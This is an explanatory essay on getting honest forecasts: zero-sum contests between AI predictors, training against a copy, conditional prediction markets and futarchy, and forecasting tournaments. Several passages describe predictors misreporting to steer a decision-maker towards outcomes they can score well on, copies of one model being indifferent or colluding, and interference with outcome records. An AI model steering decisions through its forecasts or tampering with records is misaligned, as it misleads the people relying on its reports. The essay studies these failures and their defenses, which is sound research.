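The proof is about equilibria, which are sets of reports where no predictor can raise its expected score by changing its own report. Each of two predictors can guarantee itself a score of zero by copying the other, and their scores add up to zero, so both must expect exactly zero in equilibrium. The reports in the last row are not an equilibrium because B could score 0.42 by switching to 25%, which would lead the officials to choose distancing. Exaggerating how good an option is also rules out an equilibrium. If A claimed that the risk without distancing was only 10%, the officials would do nothing, and B could score 0.49 with an honest forecast of 80%. In every equilibrium, the officials therefore take the best action and have honest forecasts for it.

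Hudson also proves that no other symmetric score achieves this for every set of preferences the asker might have, except scores that differ only by an added term based solely on the rivals' forecasts. The competition therefore has to be set up deliberately, because ordinary rewards for accuracy will not produce it.

Forecasts for rejected actions can still be somewhat wrong. An asker who wants honest forecasts for some of these actions can choose at random among those that would be acceptable if the forecasts were true. Hudson shows that, under suitable conditions, this strictly rewards honesty about all the actions in the random choice and gives the unacceptable ones no chance of being chosen. This is a considerable advantage over random choice with a single predictor, which must leave some chance of choosing the disastrous action.

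The rule for combining forecasts requires officials to act on a reassuring forecast even when the other predictor forecasts a disaster, and few would be willing to do that. Hudson proves that averaging the forecasts also works with two predictors, if the asker's preferences satisfy a standard consistency condition. With more predictors, averaging can fail. For example, if ten predictors all put the risk with distancing at 95%, none of them can change the officials' decision alone, even by forecasting 0% with distancing and 100% without. But if they could cooperate, nine of them could switch to the truth together and profit at the expense of the tenth. Hudson shows that averaging works for any number of predictors if groups can coordinate in this way. Picking one predictor at random and following its forecasts also works for any number.

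When there are many actions, the asker can find the best one by the repeated halving described earlier, or take a shortcut. One predictor first forecasts which action the asker will choose, and the competing predictors then compare that action with all the others as a group. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* points out that the first forecast cannot be part of the zero-sum contest. If that forecast is wrong, it should mostly just waste time, because honest forecasts in the second step would show that a better action was available.

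Full forecasts may also be too long for anyone to read. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) has the predictor choose a simpler grouping of the outcomes and forecast only those groups. The paper proves that no scoring rule can reliably get a single predictor to choose a suitable grouping. If a second predictor gives its own opinion and the two compete in a zero-sum contest, then in any equilibrium the first predictor chooses a suitable grouping and both are honest about the chosen action. An equilibrium exists under certain conditions.

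### When one predictor knows more

Hudson's main proofs assume that all the predictors know the true probabilities. Suppose instead that the risk of widespread infections is 25% with distancing and 30% without it. Predictor B knows this, but A wrongly believes that the risk without distancing is 90%. If B is honest, the officials impose distancing, both predictors' forecasts of the risk with distancing are correct, and B scores zero. If B claims that the risk without distancing is 24%, the officials do nothing. B's forecast is then wrong by six percentage points and A's by sixty, so B's expected score is 0.36 − 0.0036 ≈ 0.356.

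As in the solar and wind example, B gains by steering the officials towards the action about which its rival is most mistaken. Here, B gains from lying only if A overestimates the risk of the worse option by more than the difference in risk between the two options. A small disagreement is therefore unlikely to lead to a much worse decision, but a serious mistake by one predictor could. Hudson lists relaxing the assumption of shared knowledge as future work.

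Running two copies of one model makes their knowledge nearly equal, but it weakens the competition. The two predictors' scores add up to zero, so they can't both gain from a false report, and the score gives them no incentive to collude. However, if a copy expects the other to give the same answer it does, it expects a score of zero whatever it reports. The score then gives it no incentive to lie or to be honest, and any other goal it has, however weak, could determine its report. The proof assumes that each predictor treats the other's answer as fixed, as does the binary guarantee for separate predictors.

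### Training against a copy

Developers can impose this condition directly during training. Hudson tested the idea in the same artificial setting, with eight actions and eight outcomes, where networks had learned to steer a simulated asker. In one version, a network competed against an identical copy of itself, and training treated the copy's forecasts as fixed. In the other, Hudson randomly switched off parts of the network to get two slightly different forecasts and set them against each other.

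Both versions prevented the steering. Accuracy across all eight actions and the asker's results kept improving. The networks that steered still made more accurate forecasts about the action the asker chose, so an evaluator who checked only those forecasts would have preferred those networks.

Hudson then took networks that had already learned to steer and tried to train them to stop. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as ignoring the forecast's effect on the decision, as expected, since the two methods adjust the network in nearly the same way. Competition between slightly different forecasts worked faster, and left the networks more accurate and the asker better off. Hudson suspects that the differences help because the network with the more accurate forecast can gain when the asker chooses an action that both networks misjudged. The results changed little when Hudson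 averaged the forecasts, used the Brier score or added more competitors.

These tests cover only small disagreements between versions of one network, in a world simulated by another, randomly generated network. They provide little evidence about large differences in knowledge or about models that reason about their copies. It is also unclear how to use the contest in pre-training, when a language model learns from a huge body of existing text. Forecasts cannot affect events that have already happened, so subtracting a rival's score makes no difference to what the model learns. *Safe Predictive Agents with Joint Scoring Rules* concedes that it is hard to see how training on such data alone could produce incentives that carry over to forecasts people act on.

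## Conditional prediction markets in practice

An asker has to set up Hudson's contest, but traders in a prediction market already compete with their own money. In a conditional prediction market, they bet on what will happen if someone takes a stated action, and some organisations now use the prices to determine what they do. These prices can mislead an asker even if every trader is honest and well informed, because a decision often reveals information the traders lacked.

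### Bets with a refund

Suppose a company is deciding whether to build a new factory, and traders bet on whether it will make a profit next year. In the "if it builds" market, a contract pays $1 if the company makes a profit. A trader buys 100 contracts at 60 cents each. If the company does not build, the market cancels the trade and returns the $60. If the company builds and makes a profit, the trader receives $100, a gain of $40. If it builds and makes no profit, the trader loses the $60. A second market covers the choice not to build and cancels its trades if the company builds.

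Let c be the probability that the company builds, q the probability of a profit if it does, and x the price of a contract. A buyer's expected gain on each contract is

c(q − x),

because a cancelled trade gains and loses nothing. Traders profit by buying below q and selling above it, which pushes the price towards q, the conditional probability.

In *Conditional Markets*, Hanson gets the same result without refunds. Some contracts pay $1 if the United States moves troops, and others pay $1 only if it moves troops and a war follows. If people swap ten of the second kind for three of the first, they put the chance of war after a troop movement at 30%. If the troops don't move, both kinds pay nothing, so neither side of the swap gains or loses.

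The chance of building, c, affects whether traders bother to trade, though not the price at which they break even. Suppose a contract costs 60 cents and a trader thinks it is worth 70. If c is 50%, the expected gain is 5 cents, or about 8% of the money tied up. If c is 2%, the expected gain is 0.2 cents, or 0.3%, which is probably less than the trader would earn from a savings account. Prices for unlikely actions can therefore stay wrong for a long time.

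### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Robin Hanson calls government by such markets futarchy. In *Shall we vote on values, but bet on beliefs?*, Hanson (2013) proposes that voters choose the goals and traders predict which policies would achieve them. Elected representatives would oversee the measurement of national welfare after the fact, and traders would bet on how high it would be with and without each proposed policy. The government would adopt a policy if the traders expected it to raise welfare.

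Hanson has also suggested starting with companies. Open Philanthropy (2014) recorded his plan for markets in the share prices of Fortune 500 companies, conditional on whether the chief executive leaves in the next quarter. He guessed that starting them would cost about $1 million. A chief executive's departure is a clear event with visible results, so he thought these markets would make a good case for the general idea.

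Futarchy's decision rule is to take the action with the better conditional price. This exposes it to a problem Othman and Sandholm found, in which a well-informed trader with no stake in the decision can profit by causing a worse one. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) cites their result in concluding that making real decisions with conditional prediction markets is generally hard.

### How hidden news distorts the price

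Even if nobody tries to steer the decision, the price may not reflect the action's effect. Suppose the company's managers can see next year's orders and the traders cannot. The new factory would lower the chance of a profit by five percentage points whatever the orders are, but managers who see strong orders feel confident and usually build it.

| Orders | How often | Chance of profit with the factory | Chance of profit without it | How often managers build |
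|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 50% | 75% | 80% | 90% |
| Weak | 50% | 25% | 30% | 10% |

When the company builds, orders are strong nine times out of ten, so the chance of a profit is 0.9 × 75% + 0.1 × 25% = 70%. When it does not build, the chance is 0.1 × 80% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%. The contracts therefore trade at 70 cents and 35 cents, and a board that compared them would conclude that the factory doubles the chance of a profit. But the chance would be 50% if the company always built and 55% if it never did.

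The traders' price correctly estimates P(profit | build), so anyone who sold "if it builds" contracts at 50 cents would lose an average of 20 cents on each one if the company built. But the board needs P(profit | do(build)), the chance of a profit if the company builds regardless of its orders.

A good action can also look bad if taking it would reveal bad news. In *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, the blogger Dynomight imagines rumours that Tesla's chair, Robyn Denholm, has come to hate Elon Musk. Replacing Musk might raise the share price slightly. But if Denholm dismissed him, traders would conclude that the rumours were true and that she might damage the company in other ways, so the share price conditional on a dismissal would be low.

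Public news causes the same problem if it arrives after the trade but before the decision. In an example from Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*, the economy would grow by three percentage points more under the Democrats than under the Republicans, whether or not someone strikes oil. An oil strike would raise growth under either party and help the Republicans, who are in office, win the election. A Republican victory is therefore evidence of an oil strike, so the two conditional prices differ by only 1.4 points. Dynomight credits *Prediction Markets are Confounded*, a 2015 post, with the first fully general statement of the problem.

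### The argument over futarchy in 2025

One remedy is for the board to promise to decide by the prices alone, building only if the "if it builds" price is higher. The managers' view of the orders then no longer affects the choice. The prices become 50 cents with the factory and 55 cents without it, and the company rightly does not build.

Dynomight objects that some traders also know more than others. Suppose coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B has a 59% chance of being a trick coin that always lands heads, and otherwise it always lands tails. The organiser will flip whichever coin has the higher price when trading ends, pay $1 per contract for heads, and refund all bets on the other coin. Coin A is slightly more likely to land heads, but a trader may still pay more for B because someone might find out which kind of coin it is. If B always lands heads, its price will rise and the contract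 will pay $1. If it always lands tails, its price will collapse and the trader will get a refund.

Bolton Bailey tried this with real traders and, 24 hours before the market closed, revealed whether coin B always landed heads. Hanson recounts in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* that the traders bid B far above A even though they knew A was more likely to land heads. Someone who chose a coin from the early prices would have picked the worse one, though the prices were right by the close. The best plan was to wait for the reveal, then flip B if it always landed heads and A otherwise, which gives an 84% chance of heads.

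Dynomight also proves that no payout formula can correct the price if the market cancels bets when the price is below some threshold. Two traders who agree about every case in which the bet goes ahead, but disagree about the cases in which it is cancelled, will pay the same for the contract under any formula, even though they expect different results from the action. The proof covers only a single price, however, and one commenter pointed out that futarchy only needs two prices to be in the right order.

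Another commenter, So8res, argued that the order will usually be right. A trader can safely overpay for a contract that the market will probably cancel, but whoever pushes it into first place causes the coin flip and cannot count on a refund, so that trader should pay only what the contract is worth. On this view, the prices of losing options are unreliable, but the option with the highest price is still the best one. Dynomight agreed that someone who knew they were the last bidder would bid honestly, but worried that everyone would then wait until the last second to bid.

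So8res's argument breaks down if news can still arrive after a coin takes the lead. In Dynomight's second version of the game, there is a 1 in 30 chance each day that the organiser ends trading and flips the leading coin, and an equal chance that the organiser reveals the truth about coin B. If B is in the lead, the value U of a contract on it satisfies

U = 0.5 × 0.59 + 0.5 × (0.59 + 0.41U).

The first term covers the half of cases in which trading ends first, and the second covers those in which the truth comes out first. The solution is about 74 cents, so a trader will bid B above coin A's price of 60 cents. Half the time, the organiser then flips the worse coin. This lowers the chance of heads by only one percentage point here, but by the same calculation B's price would exceed A's even if B had only a 43% chance of being the heads coin.

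Hanson agrees that the prices in both games are badly biased. He attributes the bias to new information arriving after traders set a price but before someone decides, and he advises against allowing this. When the date of a decision is uncertain, he would run a new market just before each possible date, with "wait" as a third option alongside the two coins.

*Decision Selection Bias*, an earlier post by Hanson, suggests several other precautions. Decision-makers can disclose what they know before people trade. If the factory's managers published their orders, the prices would be 75 and 80 cents in a strong year and 25 and 30 cents in a weak one, which would rank the two actions correctly in both cases. Managers could also trade on what they know, although a manager with money in the market might then choose whichever action makes those trades profitable. The organiser should announce a short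 period for measuring the prices, and pay extra for information just before that period begins.

Hanson also suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the proposals that an organisation would otherwise accept, which is cheaper than randomly carrying out proposals that it would have rejected. The factory example suggests that the market would then have to be conditional on the random rejection. If the company cancels 5% of the factories it has approved, the "if it does not build" price rises only from 35 to 37 cents, because orders are still weak in most years without a factory. A separate market conditional on random cancellation would trade at 75 cents, compared with 70 cents for factories that go ahead, and that gap is the factory's true effect. But a random cancellation would have only a 2.5% chance, so hardly anyone would have a reason to trade in that market.

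Astral Codex Ten proposes a second layer of markets, where people bet on what the conditional prices will be the day before the decision. By then everyone will know whether anyone has struck oil, so today's bets on those later prices differ by the full three points. This would not help with the factory, because only the managers see the orders.

Dynomight and Hanson disagree less than the phrases "fundamental flaw" and "minor flaw" suggest. Dynomight wants more conditional markets, provided that people interpret the prices as cautiously as they would observational statistics. Hanson accepts that the prices are unreliable when the decision depends on information that traders lacked. They differ mostly on how easily a real organisation can avoid this problem.

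### Organisations that have tried it

Google, Microsoft, the CIA and British intelligence analysts have all run small trials of internal prediction markets, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* (2026). More direct evidence about using markets to make decisions comes from cryptocurrency organisations, which can write the decision rule into software.

Optimism, which supports a group of linked blockchains, ran a trial from March to June 2025. A group of forecasters and Optimism's Grants Council each chose five projects from the same 22, and each chosen project was to receive 100,000 of Optimism's tokens. The aim was to increase, over 84 days, the value of the assets that people deposited with these projects. Optimism's *Futarchy v1 Preliminary Findings* counts 430 forecasters, excluding 4,122 suspected bots, and 5,898 trades in play money.

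The forecasters and the council each picked five projects, two of which were the same. In total, the forecasters' five gained about $32.5 million more than the council's. Most of this difference came from one project, which had missed the council's top five by a single point. The forecasters also picked the project that did worst of all. Optimism's later *Season 8 Council and Board Mandate Guidance* objects that the successful project's deposits fell when measured in the cryptocurrency ether, and that most of the apparent gains came from price movements.

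The forecasts were much too high. Traders predicted a total gain of about $239 million for their five projects, but the actual gain was around $30 million. Their first choice, with a predicted gain of $59 million, gained nothing, apparently because of confusion about what counted. Optimism suspects that play money encouraged inflated predictions because traders had nothing real to lose, and that some traders bid up projects to win them grants. The second explanation may matter more, since Servan-Schreiber (2026) says in *Prediction markets can work without money on the line* that an experiment he ran more than twenty years ago disproved the claim that these markets need real money.

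Optimism's *S7 Grants Council Impact Analysis* then tested whether the grants had caused any growth by comparing projects just above and just below the grant cutoff. The fifth- and sixth-ranked projects had almost identical predictions, but only the fifth received a grant. At first the grants seemed to help. Once the analysis adjusted for how fast each project had been growing beforehand, the effect was still positive but no longer statistically significant. Only five projects received grants, so the trial could easily have missed a real effect.

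The wording of the question may have contributed to this. The organisers asked how much each project would grow if it received a grant, but not how much it would grow without one. A project that would gain $50 million without a grant and $51 million with one would rank above a project that would gain nothing without a grant and $20 million with one. Even if the answers were perfectly accurate, the grant would go to the project it helped less.

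MetaDAO, a platform on the Solana blockchain, goes further and uses market prices to make binding decisions. Its users are DAOs, online organisations whose members hold tokens and govern through software. Galaxy's *Prediction Markets’ Next Frontier* describes the usual procedure, in which people trade the organisation's token in a "pass" market and a "fail" market for each proposal. If the token is worth more in the "pass" market, the organisation carries out the proposal. The software cancels the trades in the losing market. The decision follows from the prices, as Hanson recommends, but the rule works only if the token's value depends on what the organisation is trying to achieve. Traders also can't price decisions that are too small to affect the token's value, and Blockworks' *Understanding futarchy on Solana* gives the example of changing an organisation's mascot.

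Early trading in MetaDAO's decision markets was small. Galaxy's *The State of Onchain Futarchy* put the total since May 2024 at $2.26 million. One organisation, Sanctum, attracted 1,648 participants over four votes, though some may have hoped to receive free tokens. Pine Analytics' *MetaDAO Q4 2025 Quarterly Report* counts six new fundraising launches on the platform in the last quarter of 2025, up from one in each earlier quarter. By October 2026, decision markets governed $50.5 million across 22 DAOs, according to Galaxy's *Conditional Markets Are Beginning to Blossom*. This rapid growth shows that people are using the markets more, but it is weak evidence of whether the decisions were good.

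### Manipulation and disputed results

A trader who benefits from a decision can afford to lose money on the bet. Suppose an organisation has two million tokens worth $10 each, and someone proposes that it pay them $500,000 for nothing. The token would be worth $9.75 if the proposal passed. If the rule requires the "pass" price to be 3% above the "fail" price, the proposer has to push the "pass" price to $10.30, overpaying by up to 55 cents per token. If buying 100,000 tokens is enough, the proposer loses at most $55,000 and receives $500,000. Other traders can profit by selling at the inflated price, but they would have to sell about 900,000 tokens to make the scheme unprofitable, and in a thinly traded market they may not have that many.

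*Futarchy is insecure without a trusted gatekeeper* describes several ways for a proposer to raise the "pass" price without creating matching value, and concludes that a secure system cannot yet be both fully automatic and open to everyone. MetaDAO keeps some human control. According to Blockworks, six people hold keys, and any three of them together can remove or cancel a proposal.

Some traders care more about influencing people who see the price than about the payout. K&L Gates' *2026 Mid Year Prediction Market Report* (2026) cites warnings that political actors and governments could trade to influence perceptions of an election or a war. The people a market is about also see its prices and can change the outcome. Astral Codex Ten describes how Brian Armstrong, chief executive of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, ended a call with investors by reciting words that people had bet he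 would say.

The operator of a conditional market also has to determine both whether the condition came true and what happened afterwards. In January 2026, American forces bombed Venezuela and captured its president, but the exchange Polymarket ruled that this did not meet its definition of an invasion. A market conditional on an invasion under the same definition would have refunded every bet, including those that correctly predicted the consequences.

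Changing the record of an event can also be easier than changing the event itself. Polymarket used maps from the Institute for the Study of War to settle bets on whether Russia would capture the Ukrainian town of Myrnohrad. A few hours before the deadline, the map showed a Russian advance that had not happened, and Polymarket paid out on it. The institute later said the change was unapproved, and it dismissed a staff member. A predictor that pursues a high score would have the same reason as a bettor to interfere with the record. No scoring rule prevents this, because every rule scores predictions against the recorded outcome.

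### AI traders and shared models

AI traders could make it worthwhile to bet in conditional markets whose conditions are unlikely to be met. An expected gain of 0.2 cents a contract comes to $2 on a thousand contracts, which would not pay for a human analyst's time. But Astral Codex Ten expects AI forecasters to consider questions for pennies, and suggests setting up play-money markets where they trade with one another.

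A market of many small traders might also reduce the problem of influence, since no single trader moves the price much. In the earlier example, a single forecaster's error was limited to ten points. By Treutlein and Hudson's result for averaged forecasts, that limit would fall to a hundredth of a point for each of a thousand equally weighted traders who act alone.

The protection is much weaker if the thousand traders run on only four models. Suppose each model has 250 copies and all copies of a model misreport together. Each model then acts like one forecaster with a quarter of the weight, and the limit is 2.5 points. If one model's copies control 70% of the money, its limit is seven points. (A market price is only roughly an average of the traders' forecasts, so these figures show the size of the effect and are not exact limits.)

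Copies of the same model also share honest mistakes. If a thousand traders each tend to be wrong by ten points, and their errors are unrelated, their average will typically be wrong by about 0.3 points. If the traders are instead copies of four equally common models, and all copies of a model make the same errors, the average will typically be wrong by about five points. A trader in the coin game pays extra for coin B because another trader may know which kind it is. When the other traders are copies with the same information, none of them knows, and the high price reflects only the guess each copy has already made, so it gives them no new evidence about the coin.

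Competition could make this concentration worse. Traders who forecast well gain money and therefore influence, and the owners of less successful traders have a reason to switch to the winning model. This helps make the price accurate when forecasts don't affect events, but it also gives the winning model more power to steer events when they do.

The organiser could require traders to disclose which model they use, and limit the share of money behind any one model. The organiser could also run trial markets with and without each model and compare the prices. If removing one model moves the price by several points, adding more copies of it will not give the asker an independent second opinion.

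## What human forecasting tournaments show

Forecasting tournaments score participants on accuracy instead of having them trade for money, as a market does. Researchers have collected hundreds of thousands of answers to carefully worded questions from these tournaments, so they are the best source of evidence on how a question's form changes the answers of people who are trying to be right.

### Why tournaments ask short, dated questions

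A forecaster who says something "might happen" is almost impossible to prove wrong. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, note that the phrase can mean a probability anywhere from 10% to 90%. If the event does not happen, the forecaster can still claim that it nearly did, or that it eventually will. Tournaments remove these excuses by asking for a number and setting a deadline. *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Mellers, Stone and colleagues, 2015) gives typical questions, such as whether the UN General Assembly would recognise a Palestinian state by 30 September 2011.

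In the first two years of the American intelligence agencies' forecasting tournament, 743 participants made more than 150,000 forecasts about 199 events. The Good Judgment Project beat four other research groups. Tetlock and colleagues report that its best method of combining forecasts was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts. This is less impressive than it sounds because the status quo usually holds. Tetlock (2015) says in *Edge Master Class 2015* that it held for about 70% of one year's questions, so someone who always predicted no change would have been right that often.

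A good tournament question passes the "clairvoyance test", meaning that someone who could see the future could settle it without argument. Such questions are hard to write. Astral Codex Ten describes a market with more than $100 million in bets on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit. He wore a jacket that some news organisations called a suit and others did not, and the people voting on the result changed sides several times before settling on "no". Another market asked how many people had watched the Oscars. The exchange used the first figure in the *New York Times* and kept to it when the newspaper published a higher one the next day. The rule was clear, but forecasters had to predict the newspaper's first report rather than the size of the audience.

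Strict settlement also narrows the range of questions. The easiest ones to write in bulk use data published on a schedule, such as share prices and weather readings. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) built a system of AI research agents that wrote a more varied set of 1,499 questions and settled them several months later.

### Big questions and clusters of small ones

The questions policy makers care about most, such as whether the eurozone is stable or what Russia's president intends, tend to fail the clairvoyance test. Many also look too far ahead. Superforecasters, the tournament's top performers, predicted events about 400 days away as accurately as ordinary participants predicted events 80 days away. But according to Lawfare, accuracy falls once questions run several years ahead, and there may be no past frequency to start from for rare events. Tetlock accepts the criticism that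 tournaments favor questions that are easier to score, like a drunk who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there.

His remedy is to ask a cluster of small questions that each bear on a large one. To find out whether China is becoming more aggressive, an organiser could ask about clashes with Japan around disputed islands, fishing rights in the South China Sea, drone sales and defence spending. Forecasters on each side of the debate say in advance how likely each event is if their view is right.

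Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, look for indicators that correlate strongly with the long-run outcome and weakly with one another. For example, suppose a clash between China and Japan has a 40% chance of happening within a year if China has become more aggressive, and a 20% chance if it has not. If a forecaster initially gives a 50% probability that China has become more aggressive, a clash raises that probability to 67%, and a year without one lowers it to 43%. Three events with these same chances would raise it to 89% if they were otherwise unrelated, but only to 67% if they always happened together.

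The political scientist Margaret Levi objected at the master class that several aggressive acts may each have a local cause and not add up to an aggressive policy. Tetlock agreed, and said only that the acts should tip the debate one way or the other. That seems right, and it means the big question can remain unanswered even after every question in a cluster has been resolved.

Karger and colleagues also propose reciprocal scoring, a way to score forecasts that nobody can check for decades. Two teams of top forecasters each predict the other team's median answer, and they learn within days how close they came. A team also gains nothing by changing the event itself, though the method wasn't designed for that purpose. But two teams that always answered 50% would get perfect scores. The proposal relies on ground rules that make collusion and lazy guessing impractical, and such rules would be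 harder to enforce on two copies of one AI model.

### Conditional trees

Someone still has to choose the small questions. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes a systematic way to do this, which the Forecasting Research Institute tested. The "ultimate question" in the test was whether AI would cause human extinction by 2100, with extinction defined as the population falling below 5,000.

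Twenty-one experts and three superforecasters each gave an interview of about an hour. They first estimated the risk, then named events that had at least a 10% chance of happening by a date such as 2030 and would change their estimate a lot. They then imagined that an event had happened and repeated the exercise for a later date, which produced a branching tree. A separate team turned the ideas into 75 questions with settlement rules.

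To measure how informative a question is, the researchers needed three numbers from each forecaster: the probability of the ultimate event U, the probability of the intermediate event c, and the probability of U if c happens. The probability of U if c does not happen follows from these. The value of information is then

P(c) × D(P(U | c), P(U)) + P(not c) × D(P(U | not c), P(U)),

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here a measure of how far the forecaster's estimate would move. Dividing by the entropy of P(U) gives the share of the forecaster's present uncertainty that the answer should remove.

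The bank in the earlier recession example has a 10% chance of failing overall and a 55% chance of failing in a recession. Learning whether there will be a recession removes about 24% of the uncertainty about whether the bank will fail. If there is a one in a thousand chance of a fraud that would make failure certain, learning whether the fraud exists removes 0.7%. The measure is high for events that are both plausible and important, and close to zero for a dramatic event that almost certainly won't happen.

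Eight superforecasters rated thirteen of the new questions and ten popular AI questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Manifold. Nine of the thirteen scored higher than all ten popular ones. Among questions that close by 2030, the new ones were nine times as informative on average as the popular ones (p = 0.025). Among questions that close later, they were eleven times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

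| Question | Share of superforecasters' uncertainty removed |
|---|---|
| By 2050, AI kills over a million people and the world's response is ineffective | 6.34% |
| By 2030, AI systems shut many people out of money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 3.55% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years before 2030 | 1.68% |
| Best of the popular questions: OpenAI announces that it has solved superintelligence alignment by mid-2027 | 0.28% |

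Despite the ratio of nine, the average new question for 2030 removed only about 1.2% of the uncertainty. With so few raters, a single opinion could also change a score a lot. One enthusiastic forecaster raised the score of the second question in the table, and for every question at least one person learned little or nothing from the answer. The comparison also slightly favored the new questions, because the researchers screened them for informativeness but chose the platforms' questions by popularity. The screening may not have helped much, though, since the top question in the table had failed it and the researchers added it back later.

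Concerned experts favoured different questions from the superforecasters. They put the risk of extinction at 16.8% on average, against the superforecasters' 0.25%. Their most informative question was whether the world would still lack a highly capable and demonstrably aligned AI system in 2070. It reduced the experts' uncertainty by 14.7% and the superforecasters' by 0.4%. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk (FRI)* reports a similar split, with the concerned group interested in alignment research and the sceptics in demonstrations of harm. *All forecasting is conditional forecasting*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, suggests that a shared list of conditional questions may leave out what one side thinks is important, because people who disagree often categorise the world differently. Argument does not reliably close the gap either. In a tournament described in *Subjective-probability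 forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), four months of discussion changed neither the specialists' nor the superforecasters' views much.

Forecasters also found it difficult to give conditional probabilities, and their first answers were often inconsistent. For example, a person might give a bank a 10% chance of failing, a recession a 30% chance, and the bank a 50% chance of failing if there is a recession. But the last two figures imply at least a 15% chance that the bank fails. The survey software detected such answers and prompted forecasters to revise them.

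In the last stage of the study, seven superforecasters estimated the risk of extinction under all sixteen combinations of four events. Their average overall estimate was 0.94%, up from about 0.25% in the main survey. Most of the rise came from two people who had each raised their estimate roughly fourfold. AI had advanced in the months between the two estimates, but McCaslin and colleagues think that working through the scenarios may itself have changed the forecasters' minds.

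### How splitting a question changes the answer

That second explanation is consistent with earlier research in psychology. *Support Theory*, published by Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler in 1994, describes an experiment in which Stanford undergraduates estimated the likely cause of death for a person chosen at random from all those who die in the United States each year. They put the probability of a natural cause at 58%. When the question listed natural causes separately, the answers were 22% for heart disease, 18% for cancer and 33% for other natural causes, which add up to 73%. For unnatural causes, the total rose from 32% to 53%.

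Tversky and Koehler's explanation is that people judge a description of an event and not the event itself. In their theory, the judged probability of A rather than B is

s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)),

where s is the support that comes to mind for each description. "Heart disease" and "cancer" bring up cases that "natural causes" does not, so spelling out the parts increases the support for the whole.

Anyone who splits a three-way question into yes-or-no questions should therefore expect the answers to add up to more than 100%. Scaling the answers down to total 100% may still leave their relative sizes wrong. Suppose two outcomes each seem 50% likely, and splitting the first into three parts raises its total to 65%. After scaling, the first outcome gets 57% and the second 43%, even though the forecasters have no new information.

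The number of categories in a question also affects the probabilities people give. In *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* (2005), Craig Fox and Robert Clemen showed in five studies that these probabilities are biased towards an equal split across the categories offered. They think people start by giving every category the same probability and then adjust too little. The bias was weaker in people who knew the subject well, but leading experts in decision analysis still showed it.

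A simple version of their account mixes the forecaster's real belief with an equal share, with a weight w on the equal share:

answer = (1 − w) × belief + w/n,

where n is the number of categories. Let w be 10%, and suppose the forecaster really believes that a disaster has a 1% chance. A yes-or-no question gets an answer of 5.9%, because the equal share is 50%. A question with four categories, one of them the disaster, gets 3.4%. The yes-or-no format, which makes the strongest guarantee against steering possible, is on this account the worst one for human estimates of rare events.

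Trading does not remove the bias. Ulrich Sonnemann, Colin Camerer and colleagues reported in 2013 that prices in experimental prediction markets on basketball and World Cup football were also biased towards equal probabilities for each listed outcome. The traders had no influence on the games, so if a forecaster gives different answers to one large question and to its parts, the difference does not prove that it is steering events.

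### When splitting improves an estimate

In *Judgmental Decomposition* (1994), Donald MacGregor and J. Scott Armstrong had 280 people make 1,078 estimates on ten problems. Some people estimated a quantity directly, while others used decomposition, estimating several factors to multiply together. Decomposition improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very unsure of it, but it often made estimates of more familiar quantities worse.

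Suppose an estimate is the product of three factors, people are typically wrong about each by a factor of two, and the errors are unrelated. Because the errors partly cancel, the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of about 3.3. That is much better than a direct guess that is off by a factor of ten, but much worse than one that is off by a factor of 1.5.

Related errors don't cancel, so a small error at each step can produce a large error in the final forecast. If an accident requires six failures in a row, and each has a 90% chance once the previous ones have happened, the accident has a 53% chance. A forecaster who estimates 80% for every step gets 26%. Splitting an event into alternatives tends to raise its estimated probability, as with the causes of death, while splitting it into steps can lower the estimate a great deal. Someone who wants a particular answer can choose the split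 that favors it.

Listing alternatives can also correct an oversight. One tournament question asked whether French or Swiss investigators would find the radioactive element polonium in the Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat's remains. Tetlock recalls that some forecasters answered a different question, whether Israel had killed Arafat, and said no. The best superforecasters listed several ways polonium could have got into the remains, most of which did not involve an assassination, and gave a higher probability that it would be found. The investigators did find evidence of polonium.

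It helps to ask for the probability of the whole as well as the parts. If there is a large gap between the whole and the sum of the parts, at least one answer needs another look, and the asker can spot this before the outcome is known. Tetlock and colleagues also note that pooled forecasts improve when researchers first correct individual answers that do not add up.

### Prizes for first place

Most tournaments score each answer with a proper scoring rule but reward only the people with the best scores. This removes much of the rule's incentive for forecasters to report the probabilities they believe. The Good Judgment Project, for example, gave its top forecasters the title of superforecaster and a paid trip to a conference. *Incentive Problems With Current Forecasting Competitions* (Sempere, 2020) makes the same criticism of prizes on other platforms, where finishing among the top few is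 a different goal from being accurate.

*Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which two forecasters predict one event, and the one with the better Brier score wins a prize. The first believes the event has an 80% chance, and the second reports 90%. If the first reports her true belief, she wins only if the event does not happen, which she thinks has a 20% chance. If she reports 91% instead, she wins if the event happens, so she thinks her chance of winning is 80%. The prize therefore gives her a reason to exaggerate, although the Brier score alone would not.

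Some contestants choose their forecasts to improve their chances of placing well. The winner of a 2017 contest to predict American college basketball games told the organisers that he had modelled the other entrants' likely submissions as well as the games. He then searched for the entry most likely to finish in the top five.

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest that picks its winner by a fixed rule can always make honesty strictly best. Their remedy is a lottery in which each forecaster's chance of winning is

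1/n + (1/n) × (own score − average score of the rivals),

where n is the number of forecasters and scores run from 0 to 1, with higher being better. These chances add up to 100%. The part in brackets is the score that Hudson uses to make predictors compete. Nothing a forecaster reports here can change the rivals' scores, so an honest report gives the best chance of winning.

| How the organiser picks the winner | Her chance if she honestly reports 80% | Her chance if she reports 91% |
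|---|---|---|
| Best Brier score | 20% | 80% |
| Lottery | 50.5% | 49.9% |

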